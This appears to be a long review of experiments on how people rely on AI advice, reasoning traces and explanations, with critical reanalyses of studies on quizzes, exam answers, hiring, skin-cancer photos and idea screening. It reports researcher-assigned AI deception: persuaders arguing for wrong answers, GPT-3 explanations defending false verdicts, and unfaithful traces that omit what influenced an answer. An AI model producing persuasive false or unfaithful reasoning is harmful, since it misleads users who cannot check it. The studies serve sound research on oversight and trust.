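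The format of the advice also hid errors. In earlier experiments where advisers estimated dates, an adviser could reveal that it was unreliable by dating the signing of the US constitution to 1450. A wrong choice between two options never looks that absurd, and an AI can make a plausible case for it.

The balanced design does not explain why people failed to learn from errors they seem to have noticed. Even without feedback, in the third experiment's first four conversations, the AI won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. People who rejected the AI's false claims had some reason to think worse of it, yet by the fifth conversation they trusted it no less. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

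### Whether the truth persuades better

In the first experiment's fifth conversations, Jones and colleagues found no sign that true claims were easier to defend, which might have helped people even with an adviser they couldn't assess. The AI persuaded 76% of people when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one. The second experiment showed no significant difference either.

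True claims did have an advantage across 677 disagreements combined from all four experiments, leaving out those in which the AI's record could have affected the comparison. True claims succeeded 81% of the time and false ones 71%. The gap was about 1 point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this increase came from people who were right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, their chance of being talked into the wrong answer fell from 82% to 60%. Confidence made much less difference for people who were wrong.

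Some of the advantage may also come from the AI giving up. Across all questions, AI advisers gave up on 8% of false claims, but on only one of 1,467 true ones. One question was about when a jar was half full, given that the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10. The answer is day 9, and an AI assigned to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations. Without the conversations in which the AI gave up, the advantage in the combined data falls just short of statistical significance. But leaving them out may also remove the people who argued best against a false claim.

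Telling the truth helped human advisers more than it helped the AI. In the fifth conversation, human advisers won 65% of disagreements when they had the right answer and 33% when they had the wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. People may find it harder to argue convincingly for something they believe is false. The AI may do better with the truth partly because the true answer is usually the one it would give if asked neutrally. A model that had learned a falsehood might argue better for that falsehood than for the truth.

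An earlier experiment appears to show a far larger advantage. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone, while the rest chatted with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. People gave Claude's answer 89% of the time when it argued for the right one and 46% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

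Most of those who gave the right answer would have done so anyway. Liu and colleagues did not ask for an answer before the conversation, but people working alone got 70% right. About 70% of people would therefore have already agreed with a truthful persuader, and about 30% with a deceptive one. The table gives estimates of how many people each persuader convinced to change their answer. It includes a second study with another AI model, DeepSeek v3, in which some of the questions were different and people working alone got 75% right.

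| Persuader | Right answers when it was truthful | Right answers when it was deceptive | Would-be wrong answers it corrected | Would-be right answers it spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 78% | 62% | 26% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 84% | 58% | 34% | 23% |

To get the 41%, divide Claude's improvement of 12.2 percentage points by the 29.8% of answers that would otherwise have been wrong. These are net figures, since some people may have moved away from the persuader's answer. They still show an advantage for the truth, though a smaller one than 89% against 46% suggests. (With two options, the 89% who went along with a truthful Claude ought to equal the 82% who were right. Using 89% would make the advantage larger.)

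Several differences between the studies could explain why correct answers fared better here than in Jones's first two experiments. Liu's quiz takers knew more of the answers, and people who are confident and right are the ones who resist false claims. They also earned money for being right, while Jones's participants gained nothing from accuracy. Liu's instructions described a partner whose input "may or may not be helpful", whereas Jones's called it an adviser, which may have invited more trust.

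Liu's quiz takers also seem to have grown warier. Their compliance with Claude's false claims fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with its true claims did not fall significantly. After someone had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, overall compliance with Claude dropped from 73% to 61%. Pescetelli and Yeung's account predicts such a drop after a confident disagreement. The figures don't prove that the disagreement caused it, because people who stand firm once may be more stubborn or better informed. However, compliance with human persuaders did not drop in the same way.

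Claude's confident wording may explain part of its success. It used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used more of these words tended to do better. Liu and colleagues treat this as tentative, because they only counted the words and did not vary them.

Few people start with a confident, correct answer that would help them reject a false claim. In Jones's experiments, participants were at least 90% confident in 21% of their first answers, and only 55% of those were correct, so about one in nine of all first answers was both confident and correct. The man with the blood thinner starts with no answer, so a false claim about his pills may persuade him as easily as a true one.

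## Judging exam answers with the model's reasoning in view

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an AI that could argue its case persuaded far more people than one that gave only a hint. Palod and colleagues tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning also helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, using problems too hard for most of their participants to solve.

### Five ways to show an answer

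The problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and covered maths, physics and chemistry. One was to pick the value of an integral from four options. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online because they wanted people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four more drawn at random from a larger set.

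Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it given more time, or could not solve the problem. They then read the AI's answer and said whether they thought it was correct. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of it in under 250 words. The other two groups read post-hoc explanations from DeepSeek V3. One of these groups read one-sided explanations, which argued only for the answer, and the other read two-sided ones.

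These texts read very differently. In the trace for the integral, which the AI got right, it works through the calculation and stops several times to check it ("But wait: Is that property always valid?"). The two-sided explanation's case against the same answer lists mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but the AI had made none of them. In a debate, a second adviser would argue against the answer instead.

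Participants earned $3 for about 20 minutes' work, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, up to $5 in total. Guessing would earn an average bonus of $1.00. The most accurate group averaged about $1.21 and the answer-only group $1.06, so careful reading earned very little extra. Accepting a wrong answer also cost no more than rejecting a right one.

### Whether the trace informed anyone

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Someone who accepted every answer would score 50%, because half the answers were wrong.

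False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, differs from overreliance because it can fall without anyone catching more errors. The published percentages imply that the answer-only group accepted 110 answers, 52 of them wrong (47%), and that the trace group accepted 129, 54 of them wrong (42%). The trace group accepted about as many wrong answers, but its false trust was lower because it accepted more right ones.

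The paper also reports precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. When half of the answers are wrong, these two figures give the share of wrong answers accepted:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the trace, this is 76.0% × 0.421 / 0.579, or 55%. The same calculation gives 53% for the answer alone, 58% for the one-sided explanation and 47% for the two-sided one. Palod and colleagues also report these rates directly. Their figures differ from these by about a percentage point, and the table uses theirs.

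| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 47% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 44% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 44% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 41% |

With the trace, people accepted 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, whereas persuasion alone would have raised acceptance of both. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation did, and both groups judged about 60% of answers correctly, compared with 53% for people who saw only the answer. The one-sided explanation fits the paper's conclusion a little better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but it also raised acceptance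 of right ones by 14.

Palod and colleagues also write that the two-sided explanation was the only display with which people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. But their own figures show that people did both with the summary too.

The two-sided explanation mainly made people more cautious than the trace did. They accepted 57% of all answers with it and 65% with the trace. The better display therefore depends on how often the AI is right and which mistakes do more harm. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people kept accepting answers at these rates, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation. If it were right 30% of the time, the figures would be 55% and 57%. The man with the blood thinner would probably be safer with the two-sided explanation.

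### What groups of 25 can establish

None of these differences is well established. Palod and colleagues tested each display only against the two-sided explanation. They did not test the trace against the answer alone, the comparison that matters most for their claim about traces. A rough calculation from the published rates, treating every judgement as independent, puts the trace's effect on discrimination at 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +34, so the trace may have helped a great deal or done slight harm. A study would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 15 points, and nearly 200 per group to detect the 7-point gap between the trace and the two-sided explanation in how often people accepted wrong answers.

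Only two of the twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance were significant at p < 0.05. People judged answers more accurately with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers with it than with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running twelve tests. A simpler comparison in the same appendix estimates the gain in accuracy from the two-sided explanation over the answer alone at between −3 and +17 points. The tests found no significant difference between the trace and the two-sided explanation in accuracy or in acceptance of either right or wrong answers.

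The four problems that everyone saw could have given a cleaner comparison, because a gap between groups judging the same problems can't come from differences in difficulty. Palod and colleagues included them for this reason but report results only for all eight problems together. Their data are too limited to establish that traces inform people, and they don't support the claim that traces merely persuade.

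### People who could not solve the problem

The average participant knew something about some of the problems. The next table groups judgements by what participants said about the problem before they saw the AI's answer. It gives the share of judgements that were correct, with false trust in brackets.

| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer immediately" | Might solve it given more time | "I cannot solve this" |
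|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% (29%) | 47% (51%) | 47% (54%) |
| Full trace | 64% (33%) | 62% (41%) | 59% (44%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79% (21%) | 52% (45%) | 57% (48%) |
| One-sided explanation | 77% (33%) | 61% (37%) | 51% (54%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 62% (29%) | 64% (36%) | 57% (46%) |

Palod and colleagues write that the two-sided explanation helped most when people weren't confident they could solve the problem. That is true of people who might have solved it with more time. But among those who said they could not solve it at all, the trace did slightly better than the two-sided explanation on both measures. These people were in much the same position as Goldman's novice, and the one-sided explanation left them close to guessing, at 51%.

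Gaps of a few points mean little here because some cells may be tiny. The 62% and 77% in the first column match 8 and 10 correct judgements out of 13. The answer-only group scored 47% twice, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. People who already know the solution may plausibly do best when they see only the answer, but there are too few cases to confirm this.

### Reasoning that people found helpful

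After judging each answer, participants who had seen any reasoning said whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. Palod and colleagues call this ironic, since the trace was the only one of these texts that R1 wrote while working towards its answer. A model other than R1 wrote the one-sided explanations.

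The ratings also suggest how traces might help people judge answers. The published percentages imply that people found the trace helpful for 62 of 100 right answers and 51 of 100 wrong ones. For one-sided explanations, the figures were 84 and 82. A model told to defend an answer can apparently write a defence that looks about as helpful when the answer is wrong as when it is right. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may be harder to follow, although the 11-point gap for traces could be chance.

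People were more likely to accept an answer when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found it helpful, compared with 53% and 22% when they didn't. Palod and colleagues infer that people become worse at detecting errors as explanations become more convincing. But participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so someone who had just decided that an answer was wrong would probably say the reasoning hadn't helped, whatever had led to that decision.

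### Traces and people's estimates of their own scores

A much larger experiment found no benefit from traces. In *Explaining Too Much*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people in the US answer ten logic questions like those in the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI at least once on each question, using a chat window beside the questions. They then chose their own answers, whereas Palod's participants only had to accept or reject the AI's. The AI alone got five of the ten right. At the end, participants estimated their own scores.

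| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 10 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Own estimate | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Overestimate | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

People who saw the full trace scored significantly lower than the other two groups but thought they had done about as well, so they overestimated their scores by more. In all three groups, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores, even though the instructions promised a 40p bonus for an accurate estimate.

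The trace may not have caused the lower scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not expose its full trace, so Fernandes and colleagues used another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, for the group that saw the trace and GPT-5 for the other two. They picked questions on which both models did equally well, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have answered those better. The trace group also had to press a button after reading the trace to see the AI's final answer.

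The summary and answer-only groups both used GPT-5, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the summaries. Their scores were nearly identical, and a confidence interval calculated from the published figures rules out a benefit from summaries of more than about a quarter of a question. Following the AI on every question would have earned only five points, so scores should have risen if summaries had made people much better at spotting its errors. Yet the people who saw summaries trusted the AI more. This result is more relevant to ordinary users, because commercial assistants usually show summaries. It is also stronger evidence than anything in the exam experiment that reasoning can persuade people without helping them judge the answers.

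Fernandes and colleagues also found that people overestimated their scores more when they had found the chat interesting and exciting. Both traces and summaries encouraged this enjoyment. Once the researchers accounted for it, trust in the AI helped little in predicting overestimation. They suggest that people take a smooth, engaging conversation as a sign that they themselves are doing well. However, they measured enjoyment and trust together after the task, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain.

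Participants who said they did more to plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking while using the AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.18).

Participants' comments show that they used the same text in different ways. In the full-trace group, 35% mainly took their answers from the AI, and one person wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's. Among those shown summaries, the figures were 28% and 29%. Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking people for their own reasoning before showing them the model's, but did not test this.

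### When the reasoning itself is flawed

Visible reasoning could protect people if they noticed its mistakes. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people six factual questions, each with an AI's answer and step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was sound for three questions and flawed for the other three. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the AI answered no. The sound reasoning placed Miami in Florida, while the flawed version placed it in California, then noted that it lies on the Atlantic and reached the same conclusion. Some of the texts ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt.

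| What varied | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |
| Sentence expressing certainty | 96% |
| No such sentence | 91% |
| Sentence expressing doubt | 84% |

People responded to flaws in the reasoning, but a single sentence about the AI's confidence made at least as much difference (12 points, compared with 8 for the flaws). Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when people clicked a button made no detectable difference.

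A correct answer can come with flawed reasoning. The answer about Miami was right in both versions, so anyone who rejected it because of the bad geography made a mistake. Sun and colleagues varied the reasoning and kept the answer the same, so their results can't show whether seeing the reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also claim that showing flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing none, but every group in their study had access to the reasoning.

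In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested reasoning that defended false verdicts. They had 1,192 Americans rate 20 headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI called the statement true or false, and people could revise their rating. Some people saw only this verdict, while others also read an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

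Wrong verdicts shifted people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and deceptive explanations shifted beliefs more than honest ones. The 1-to-5 rating scale may explain part of the second result. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

One of the paper's published examples also appears to have its labels reversed. The paper labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who believed that explanation became better informed. Mistakes like this could make deception look more effective than it was, at least for the trivia. However, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports the same pattern among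 nearly 600 people who judged only headlines.

Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, meaning that their claims wouldn't support the verdict even if true. In one invalid explanation, GPT-3 gave as support for a headline about the American news channel Newsmax planning to expand that the channel supports Donald Trump and has hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true of a channel with no plans to expand.

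A reader can notice that an explanation doesn't support its conclusion without knowing whether its claims are true. Goldman doubted that a novice can judge how well an expert's premises support a conclusion. That seems right for the solution to an integral, but explanations about everyday news are easier to judge. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people logic, although people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably protected from deceptive explanations. The study also used only 28 headlines, and the valid and invalid deceptive explanations were about different ones, so other differences between the headlines may have affected the results. And checking the logic can't reveal that a valid explanation starts from a false claim.

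### Why a trace may not describe how the model got its answer

A language model produces each word through a very large number of numerical operations, and its reasoning trace contains only the words. Training a model to reach correct answers does not specifically train it to describe those operations accurately. Fernandes and colleagues cite studies in which the trace did not match the model's underlying computation, and Palod and colleagues cite others that found only a loose link between the correctness of a trace and the correctness of its answer.

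Suppose the man taking the blood thinner mentions that a friend stopped taking his pills before an extraction. That remark could influence an assistant to recommend the same, even though its trace discusses only the risk of bleeding. Researchers call such a trace unfaithful because it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

An unfaithful trace can still help a reader find errors. If each step of a calculation follows from the one before, the result is right no matter how the model arrived at it. Students can check textbook proofs even though the proofs rarely describe how mathematicians found them. In the exam experiment, DeepSeek V3's two-sided explanations could not record how R1 reached its answers, yet people could tell right answers from wrong ones as well with them as with R1's own traces. Even a perfectly faithful trace is little use to a reader who can't tell which step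 is wrong, and it may reassure a reader who shares a misconception it records.

Faithfulness matters more when people use a trace to find out what influenced the answer. The man can't check the pharmacology, but he knows his friend is not a doctor and may take a different drug. If the trace showed that his friend's example had influenced the advice, he would have a good reason to doubt it. A trace that covered only bleeding and clots would leave out the one part of the reasoning he could judge.

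## Hiring decisions where the person knows something the AI does not

A non-expert can know facts about his own case that the AI adviser doesn't. The man with the blood thinner might remember bleeding for hours after his last extraction but not think to mention it. An assistant could then reason correctly from what he typed and still give him the wrong advice. Checking the reasoning for mistakes would not help him, because there may be none. He has to trust his own information enough to overrule the answer.

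Visible reasoning might make people less willing to use knowledge the AI lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They had 752 people play hiring managers while an AI recommended hiring or rejecting each candidate.

### A rating the AI never saw

Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. Personality fit stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw only education and experience, the only ratings the AI ever had. In the next 20, they also saw personality fit and were told in the instructions that the AI did not have it.

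The researchers generated the true outcomes with a logistic formula, which turns a weighted sum of the ratings into a probability:

P(hire) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = c + education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

The constant c sets how many candidates deserve the job overall. Personality fit has the largest weight, and if the three ratings vary equally and independently, it accounts for 48% of the variation in s. If a candidate rated 3 on everything has a 50% chance of deserving the job, someone with a 1 for education and a 3 for experience has a 12% chance if their personality fit is 3, but a 73% chance if it is 5. An AI that has only the education and experience ratings can't tell these two candidates apart.

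Neither the participants nor the AI knew the formula, so both had to work from the same ten past hiring decisions. Without personality fit, those decisions look inconsistent, because the company hired only one of two candidates who both had a 3 for education and a 2 for experience. Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people who saw the same two ratings, but less accurate than people who saw all three.

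Participants first decided on each candidate without the AI, then saw its recommendation and decided again. Each correct decision, first or final, earned 7.5 cents. Paying for the first decision gave participants a reason to form their own view before seeing the AI's. Otherwise, they might have agreed with the AI to avoid thinking about the candidate, or because its answer was the first one they considered. Nobody saw the correct answers during the task, so the groups couldn't differ in how much they learned from feedback.

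One group saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. A second group read one paragraph of reasoning, and a third read roughly three paragraphs.

### Four points more agreement

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the AI's, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions that matched the AI's, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
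| Accuracy gained between the halves | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Every group followed the AI less and became much more accurate once they had the extra rating. But people who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about 4 points more often than people who saw none, and gained 2 to 3 points less from the rating. These differences are statistically significant, although the smaller gain with brief reasoning is only barely so (p = 0.042). One paragraph of reasoning raised agreement about as much as three.

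Whether extra agreement with the AI helps depends on who is right when the person and the AI disagree. Suppose a manager disagrees with the AI about four candidates. Following the AI on all four gives her two more correct decisions than following her own view if the AI is right about three of them, but two fewer if it is right about only one. With two options, exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so the side that is more accurate overall must be right in most of them. The AI was more accurate in the first half, where Chen and colleagues report that showing its reasoning modestly improved accuracy. In the second half, the person was more accurate and often disagreed because of a rating the AI didn't have.

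The first-half improvement also makes reasoning look more harmful than it was. The accuracy gain in the table is second-half accuracy minus first-half accuracy, so a better first half shrinks it even if second-half accuracy stays the same. If reasoning only moved people towards the AI, it can have raised first-half accuracy by no more than the rise in agreement, which was 1.3 points in the brief group and 2.0 in the extensive group. On that assumption, brief reasoning lowered second-half accuracy by between 0.7 and 2.0 points, and extensive reasoning lowered it by between 1.2 and 3.2.

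These effects are small. A four-point difference in agreement is less than one candidate in 20, and even the full shortfall in accuracy would have cost a participant only 3 to 5 cents. People who saw reasoning still got 82% to 89% of the benefit that people who didn't see it got from the private rating, so "crowds out" in the paper's title is too strong.

The task was also artificial. Real managers rarely have their impression of a candidate as a number from 1 to 5, on the same scale as the qualifications, with instructions pointing out that the AI lacks it. A vaguer impression might be easier to talk someone out of, though a manager who had met the candidate might hold on to it more firmly. Participants also spent 20 rounds with a fairly reliable AI before the private rating appeared, and may have got used to agreeing with the AI.

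### Reasoning rewritten to support the decision

The main objection to the experiment concerns the text participants read. Chen and colleagues found the reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro too long to show, so they used a language model to shorten it. For the extensive version, they told the model to give "THREE alternative reasons that support the final decision", written as if the AI were still making up its mind. For the brief version, they told it to give the first line of reasoning that was enough to reach a decision, and not to use endings such as "difficult to decide".

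Chen and colleagues themselves distinguish a model's reasoning from ordinary explanations because reasoning contains self-checks, inconsistencies and signs of doubt, and isn't designed to persuade. Their prompts would have removed much of that, leaving something like a one-sided explanation written in the style of a reasoning trace. It may have persuaded people as advocacy does.

The published example is about a candidate rated 1 for education and 3 for experience. According to the text, the company has hired people with so little education only when they had the highest level of experience. That is true, but the records contain just one such person. The text also leaves out two candidates with identical ratings and opposite outcomes, who would have reminded a reader that education and experience alone don't determine who is hired.

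Chen and colleagues say their shortened text replicates the summaries that users see in ChatGPT and Gemini. That justifies the shortening only if those summaries leave out doubts and counterevidence about as much as the shortened text does.

A less persuasive tone might not have changed much. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people rely more on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, and no style detectably changed accuracy. But all of these texts explained a prediction, so the results don't show how people would respond to reasoning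 that goes back and forth.

To test that, an experimenter would show the same recommendations in at least three ways: with no reasoning, with the complete trace, and with a version rewritten to support the decision. Adding a summary that kept the doubts would help separate the effect of shortening the text from the effect of making it one-sided. The experiment would need a model whose full trace is available and problems simple enough to keep traces readable. Palod and colleagues showed unedited traces to people who couldn't check the answers, but participants in this experiment would also need private information that sometimes outweighs the AI's recommendation. The main measure would be how often they overruled the AI in those cases.

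Such a test would also have to keep waiting times equal across groups. In Chen's experiment, the spinner lasted about as long as the brief text, so people with the extensive text waited longer than both other groups. The test would need more people too. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests about 500 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy gains.

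Reasoning could also help by showing people what the AI doesn't know, but the experiment removed this benefit because participants already knew that the AI had no information about personality fit. Outside the laboratory, the man with the blood thinner might read several paragraphs about clots, notice that none mentions his last extraction, and realise that he never told the assistant about it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) provides some evidence for this kind of benefit. In one experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate.

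### Laypeople and doctors judging skin photographs

Chen and colleagues did not test experts, who might trust their own knowledge more than the participants did. Experts can also protect themselves by finding the flaw in a bad explanation, whereas someone relying on a private fact may have to overrule a good one.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, compared laypeople with doctors. In it, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the verdict, some saw similar photographs, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images. The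 table shows how the AI's help changed participants' accuracy.

| Shown with the AI's verdict | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Laypeople deferred most to the language model's explanations. Compared with the bare verdict, these explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Over all 12 photographs, the gain was larger with the explanations (7.7 points) than with the bare verdict (4.8), because the AI was usually right. If people kept responding in the same way, that advantage would disappear with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

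The evidence for these differences is modest. Each person saw only two wrong verdicts, and the extra harm from language-model explanations is only just significant (p = 0.035). The displays did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. The explanations were also post-hoc, because GPT-4V was explaining the verdict of a separate image model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident.

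In one case the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, with the explanation that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a layperson who looks for it in an irregular mole will probably find it. Checking the explanation therefore led people towards the wrong answer.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and using it raised that by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions barely lowered their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted the AI's errors.

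That conclusion is hard to draw from these doctors because their accuracy was only 11.5% to begin with, so it could not fall much further. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has deferred to it completely, but her accuracy stays the same.

Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, and found that a larger share of the students than of the doctors were "deferential", meaning that they were never right when the AI was wrong. But this measure can also count doctors who ignore the AI as deferential. A doctor who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would miss both of two photographs that the AI got wrong 78% of the time. Expertise may well protect people from bad explanations, but a fair test needs cases that the doctors can usually diagnose on their own.

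Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the researchers suggest asking users for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's. But in their data, the order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. Chen's participants always decided first, and the reasoning still moved them towards the AI, so deciding first is at best a partial safeguard.

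The doctors also saw only a photograph, without the private information they would have in a clinic, such as the patient's age and history. A doctor who knew that a rash had appeared after a walk in tick-infested woods would have both expertise and a fact the AI lacked. This experiment can't show how well she would use them if the AI gave a fluent explanation for a different diagnosis.

### Screening ideas without a correct answer

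Expertise made no detectable difference in a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage*. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, and had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screen 48 real entries to a health equity competition. The screeners worked without AI help, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, or with that recommendation and a written rationale.

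Screeners who had the AI's help were 9 points more likely to reject an entry. When the grounds for rejection were matters of judgement, screeners followed the AI 12 points more often if it gave a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when the grounds were objective, such as a measurable requirement. This may be because people can check an objective claim against the application but have nothing definite to check a judgement against.

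Experts and volunteers responded in the same way. But "expert" here meant an employee, sponsor or reviewer of MIT Solve, who may have known little about health, so the result is weak evidence that specialists are as easily influenced as anyone else.

Following the AI more often did not improve the screeners' decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners with either kind of AI help did better than those working alone, but adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement.

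*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports a newer version that is less favourable to rationales. In that analysis, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel wanted to keep, and to correctly overrule the AI less often. "Correctly" here means in agreement with the panel, so a screener who rejected an entry because she knew of a local problem the panel had missed would be counted as wrong.

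## Sources, contradictions and citations as evidence

On matters of judgement, the MIT Solve screeners had nothing definite to check the AI's rationales against. A source gives people something to check outside the answer, and they can notice a contradiction inside it without knowing the subject. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied both. (A different Kim led the course-planning experiment.)

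### What explanations and links did

The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. One question asked how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if each square gets twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant believed its answer until they checked the sources. Other people grew suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself, for example by saying that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo but that each had hosted twice.

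Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the answer is no). An invented assistant called Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly, and participants got no feedback. Theta's answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with links to three web pages, or with both.

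| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Links | 73% | 68% | +5 points |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | +3 points |

A negative figure means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible.

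Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. A rough calculation suggests that the 5-point rise for wrong answers without links could be chance, but the 9-point rise for wrong answers with links is less likely to be. Without an explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

Right and wrong answers came with links equally often, so people couldn't tell which answers were right just from seeing links, but they could check by opening them. Kim and colleagues report that the linked pages were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, so someone who opened one could find a population figure that disproved Theta's answer. Invented pages or dead links would presumably not help in this way.

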